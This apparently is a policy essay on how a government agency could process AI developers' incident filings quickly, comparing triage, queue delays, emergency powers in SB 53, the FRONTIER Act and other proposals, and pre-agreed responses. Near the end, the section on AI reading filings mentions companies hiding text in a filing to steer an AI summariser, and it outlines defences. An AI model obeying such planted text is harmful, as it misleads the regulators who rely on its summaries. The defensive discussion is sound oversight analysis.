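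### Reading the urgent filings first

Staff can triage filings rather than read them in the order they arrive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists how to triage AI incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. At least one of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

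Triage can help a great deal when an agency is near its limit. Suppose one in ten filings is urgent at the agency that receives 9.5 a month. If staff drop everything for urgent filings, those take an average of just over three days instead of two months, and the others take an average of 2.2 months.

Triage works only if someone recognises the urgent filings on arrival. An urgent filing missorted into the ordinary pile would wait slightly longer than it would have without triage. A clerk or a simple program could make the first sort from a few standard fields, such as whether a new model has entered internal use, whether the share of AI output that people review has fallen by half, and whether the company has left any figure blank.

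The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, receives far more reports than its roughly 300 employees can read. American banks must send it a *suspicious activity report*, usually within 30 days, when they detect a transaction that looks like money laundering or another crime. It received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, or around 15,000 per employee. Banks face penalties for failing to file and almost none for filing too much, so they report when in doubt. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports.

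That percentage understates the system's value, because investigators search the database when they already have a suspect, and a report can help them years later without anyone contacting the bank. An AI agency could not rely on later searches, because a filing about a sudden change in research speed is of little use unless someone reads it promptly. The agency would receive far fewer filings, since even weekly ones from ten developers would come to about one for every 9,000 suspicious activity reports. But a small agency could fall behind after a few hundred unnecessary filings.

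### Supervisors who knew and waited

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although its supervisors had already found many of its weaknesses. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr. The review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. In November 2021, supervisors told the bank about weaknesses in how it planned for a sudden loss of deposits. In August 2022, they lowered its management rating and began preparing an agreement that would require it to fix the problems. They had not finished the agreement when the bank failed about seven months later. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

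Barr's review found that supervisors responded slowly partly because they had underestimated how serious the problems were as the bank grew. Staff also described pressure to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion and to reduce the burden on banks. Each request for more evidence probably seemed prudent to the person who made it.

These supervisors had much of what continuous access would give an AI agency, including regular contact with the bank and the right to see its records. They also had decades of experience with failing banks. An AI agency would have less experience and a harder measurement problem, so it would be at least as tempted to wait for one more quarter of data. It could resist by giving its own staff deadlines. For example, once a finding had stayed open for 30 days, a named official would have to order a remedy or sign a statement explaining why not.

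### Powers to act quickly

The proposals differ most in whether the government can act before a court has ruled. ARI's blueprint would allow it to do so for 72 hours. Only senior officials in offices named in the statute would have this power, and they could halt work, order a specific safeguard, or recall a released model. If the government asks a court for more time, the order would stay in force while the court considers the request, but would lapse if the court hasn't ruled within a fixed period.

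The emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lasts much longer. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. Courts could not review the first order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. An order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, which matters if the model is helping to build its own successor.

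An outside verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide whether to issue an order. This is the most important deadline, and almost the only one the bill leaves out. Without it, a referral could wait as long as the agreement with Silicon Valley Bank did. Congress could fix this by requiring a written decision within, say, five days.

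Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government would need to show the court an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to gather that evidence while the model stayed in use.

Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the federal centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes and would have no power to block anything. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

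A backlog would be harmful under OpenAI's rule. In the queue model, the chance that a job takes longer than t months is e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t). With a one-month deadline and a capacity of ten evaluations a month, the centre would miss the deadline for 14% of models at 8 arrivals a month and for 61% at 9.5. OpenAI reasonably worries that an underfunded office could otherwise hold up the whole industry just by being slow. But under the rule, the government would face no consequences for underfunding the office. The evaluation would also come too late for a model that had been doing research inside the company for months.

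SB 53 gives California no emergency power over a model. The state's Attorney General can only seek penalties afterwards, from a large developer that fails to report, makes a false statement or breaks its own safety framework. This fits the law's purpose, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe as producing evidence for future policy, but it means the state can do little in the first week of an emergency.

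| Law or proposal | Can officials stop internal use before a court rules? | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Yes, for 72 hours, or longer once they ask a court | Criteria in the statute, then substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for up to 45 days, then by renewable 90-day orders | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | No | Imminent catastrophic risk, to a court |
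| OpenAI | No | Not applicable, since officials can only recommend |
| California SB 53 | No | A violation of the law, for a penalty afterwards |

None of these emergency powers fits a sudden rise in research speed very well. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws, so faster research alone would not justify an order. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, similarly criticizes the bill's treatment of incidents because the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

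Milder powers would be easier to use early, because an official who isn't sure that a change is dangerous can still justify asking about it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time, including after a substantial change to a model. An agency could also shorten the reporting interval, send in examiners, or require people to review a minimum share of AI output.

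### The case against quick powers

An official who acts quickly will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an agency receives 40 quarterly filings in an average year, one of which describes a real emergency. Officials recognise real emergencies 90% of the time but also mistake 5% of ordinary filings for emergencies. They would issue an average of 0.9 justified orders and about two mistaken ones a year, so roughly two orders in three would be wrong. With 520 weekly filings, one emergency and the same error rates, about 29 orders in 30 would be wrong. Acting on an alarm without checking it first is therefore more dangerous when reports are more frequent.

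A mistaken order can be expensive. The largest developers under the FRONTIER Act have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $9 million a day. If an order stopped all their AI work, a 72-hour halt would idle at least $27 million and a 45-day halt at least $410 million. The company might also lose its lead to a less careful rival. IFP therefore wants any policy in this area to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. It also warns that slowing the most advanced AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases.

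A more serious objection is that officials could abuse an emergency power to punish a company or help its competitor. Critics quoted by ABC News already worry that the White House's closer involvement with CAISSI could politicise its findings. IFP's criteria for a good policy include not creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, a political appointee would issue the order, and no ordinary court challenge would be possible for weeks.

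However, the government already intervenes without a statute. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models based on unspecified criteria. A law with written criteria could restrain officials more than current practice does. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

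Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. For research automation, the best compromise is a short order that covers only the dangerous activity, because officials can easily undo it if they turn out to be wrong. That favours ARI's 72 hours over 45 days for a first order, provided the agency has enough staff to prepare a court case in three days. It probably doesn't, because it has only 22 people and many other duties.

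### Letting AI read the filings

AI could read filings much faster than the staff an agency can afford. OpenAI suggests that independent assessors use AI in their reviews, and a government office could do the same. A model could compare each filing with the previous one, recalculate the figures, list omissions and draft questions for the company. An analyst would then start with a list of discrepancies.

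If AI doubled the capacity of the agency that receives 9.5 filings a month, from 10 to 20, the queue formula gives an average time of about three days, down from two months. But companies will also use AI to write filings, and if they sent twice as many, the average would be a month.

If the agency read a filing with a model built by the company that sent it, the model might share whatever blind spots affected the filing, or be biased towards the company's claims. It would be safer to use two models from other developers and have a person examine every disagreement between them. Because the filings contain trade secrets, the models would have to run on computers that the agency controls. A company could also hide text in a filing that steers a model towards a favourable summary. Converting every filing to plain text would remove most such tricks, and the standard forms would leave little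 room for the rest.

Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in a well-written summary shows what is missing. The agency could have a person read one filing in ten in full before seeing the summary, then compare the summary with the filing. It could also occasionally plant an error in a test filing and count how often the models and the analysts find it.

Using AI to read reports faster does not shorten the time an agency needs to decide how to respond. Someone with legal authority still has to weigh the evidence and take responsibility for the result, and AI will not make lawyers, ministers and judges meet sooner.

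### Responses agreed in advance

An agency can act faster if it has already decided how to respond to each kind of finding. IFP recommends that CAISI write guidelines for this now, with "if-then" commitments that tie a set response to a certain capability or level of risk. Crossing a threshold would start a discussion about moving people and computing power from automated research to safety work, to society's defences, or to wider use of existing AI. IFP does not want the government to commit to the guidelines yet, and sees most of their value in the planning.

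ARI's version goes further because it would be binding. Each company's safety framework would have to state the conditions under which the company will stop developing or using a model. If the company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled the disagreement. Officials would then be enforcing a promise instead of arguing for an emergency order, which is one reason ARI expects emergency orders to be rare.

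An agreed list might look like this. The findings come from measures discussed earlier, but the responses and time limits are only illustrations.

| Finding | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of research rises ten points since the last report | Company explains the rise and sends figures monthly | 1 week |
| Share of AI output that people review falls by half | Company adds no more agents until the share recovers | 3 days |
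| A key measure doubles in under 13 weeks | Agency places examiners at the company | 1 week |
| Company can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold | Company pauses that model's unsupervised research | 24 hours |

Such lists may also be easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown. IFP notes that some of the disagreement comes from different predictions about how far automation and the resulting speed-up can go. People who expect no explosion can accept a strict response to a threshold they think no company will reach.

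The thresholds may turn out to be wrong. Officials might set one too low, so that it stops harmless work, or choose a measure that a company can manipulate. A yearly review would help, and so would letting a senior official suspend a response by giving written reasons within a day. The response would then happen unless someone objected, unlike at Silicon Valley Bank, where nothing happened until everyone had agreed.

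### Total delay under three arrangements

The earlier example followed a change that happened on the worst possible day. The figures below are for a change at an average point in the quarter, and all of them are assumptions. Quarterly reports need no separate time for noticing the change, because it shows up in the reported numbers. The live-feed figures are for an agency with a permanent team that already knows which readings are unusual.

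| Arrangement | Waiting or noticing | Preparing or filing | Reading or triage | Deciding | Total | Deciding as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | 6.5 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 18.5 weeks | 22% |
| Trigger | 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 50% |
| Live feed | None | None | 1 week | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 80% |

The agency takes four weeks to decide in each case, which is a small part of the delay under quarterly reporting but most of it with a live feed. The next table shows how much progress AI research would make during each total delay at today's pace, and how much it would make if a response agreed in advance cut the decision to three days.

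| Arrangement | Progress during the delay, at today's pace | At ten times today's pace | At ten times, with a three-day decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | 4.3 months | 3.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Trigger | 1.8 months | 1.5 years | 10 months |
| Live feed | 1.2 months | 11.5 months | 3.3 months |

At today's pace, the slowest arrangement leaves the government about four months behind, which is uncomfortable but probably tolerable for most purposes. At ten times that pace, research would advance as far during the four weeks of deciding alone as it now does in about nine months.

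The assumption of two weeks' reading for a trigger is optimistic because it supposes that the agency has no backlog. At 95% of capacity, reading would average two months, and the total would rise from 8 weeks to almost 15. Four weeks for a decision may also be optimistic. If officials took as long as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had spent on their unfinished agreement, the total delay would be about 30 weeks even with a live feed.

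The total delay is about 4.4 weeks with a trigger and a three-day decision, compared with five weeks for a live feed and a four-week decision. An agency that already receives prompt notices would therefore gain more from settling its responses in advance than from getting a faster data feed.
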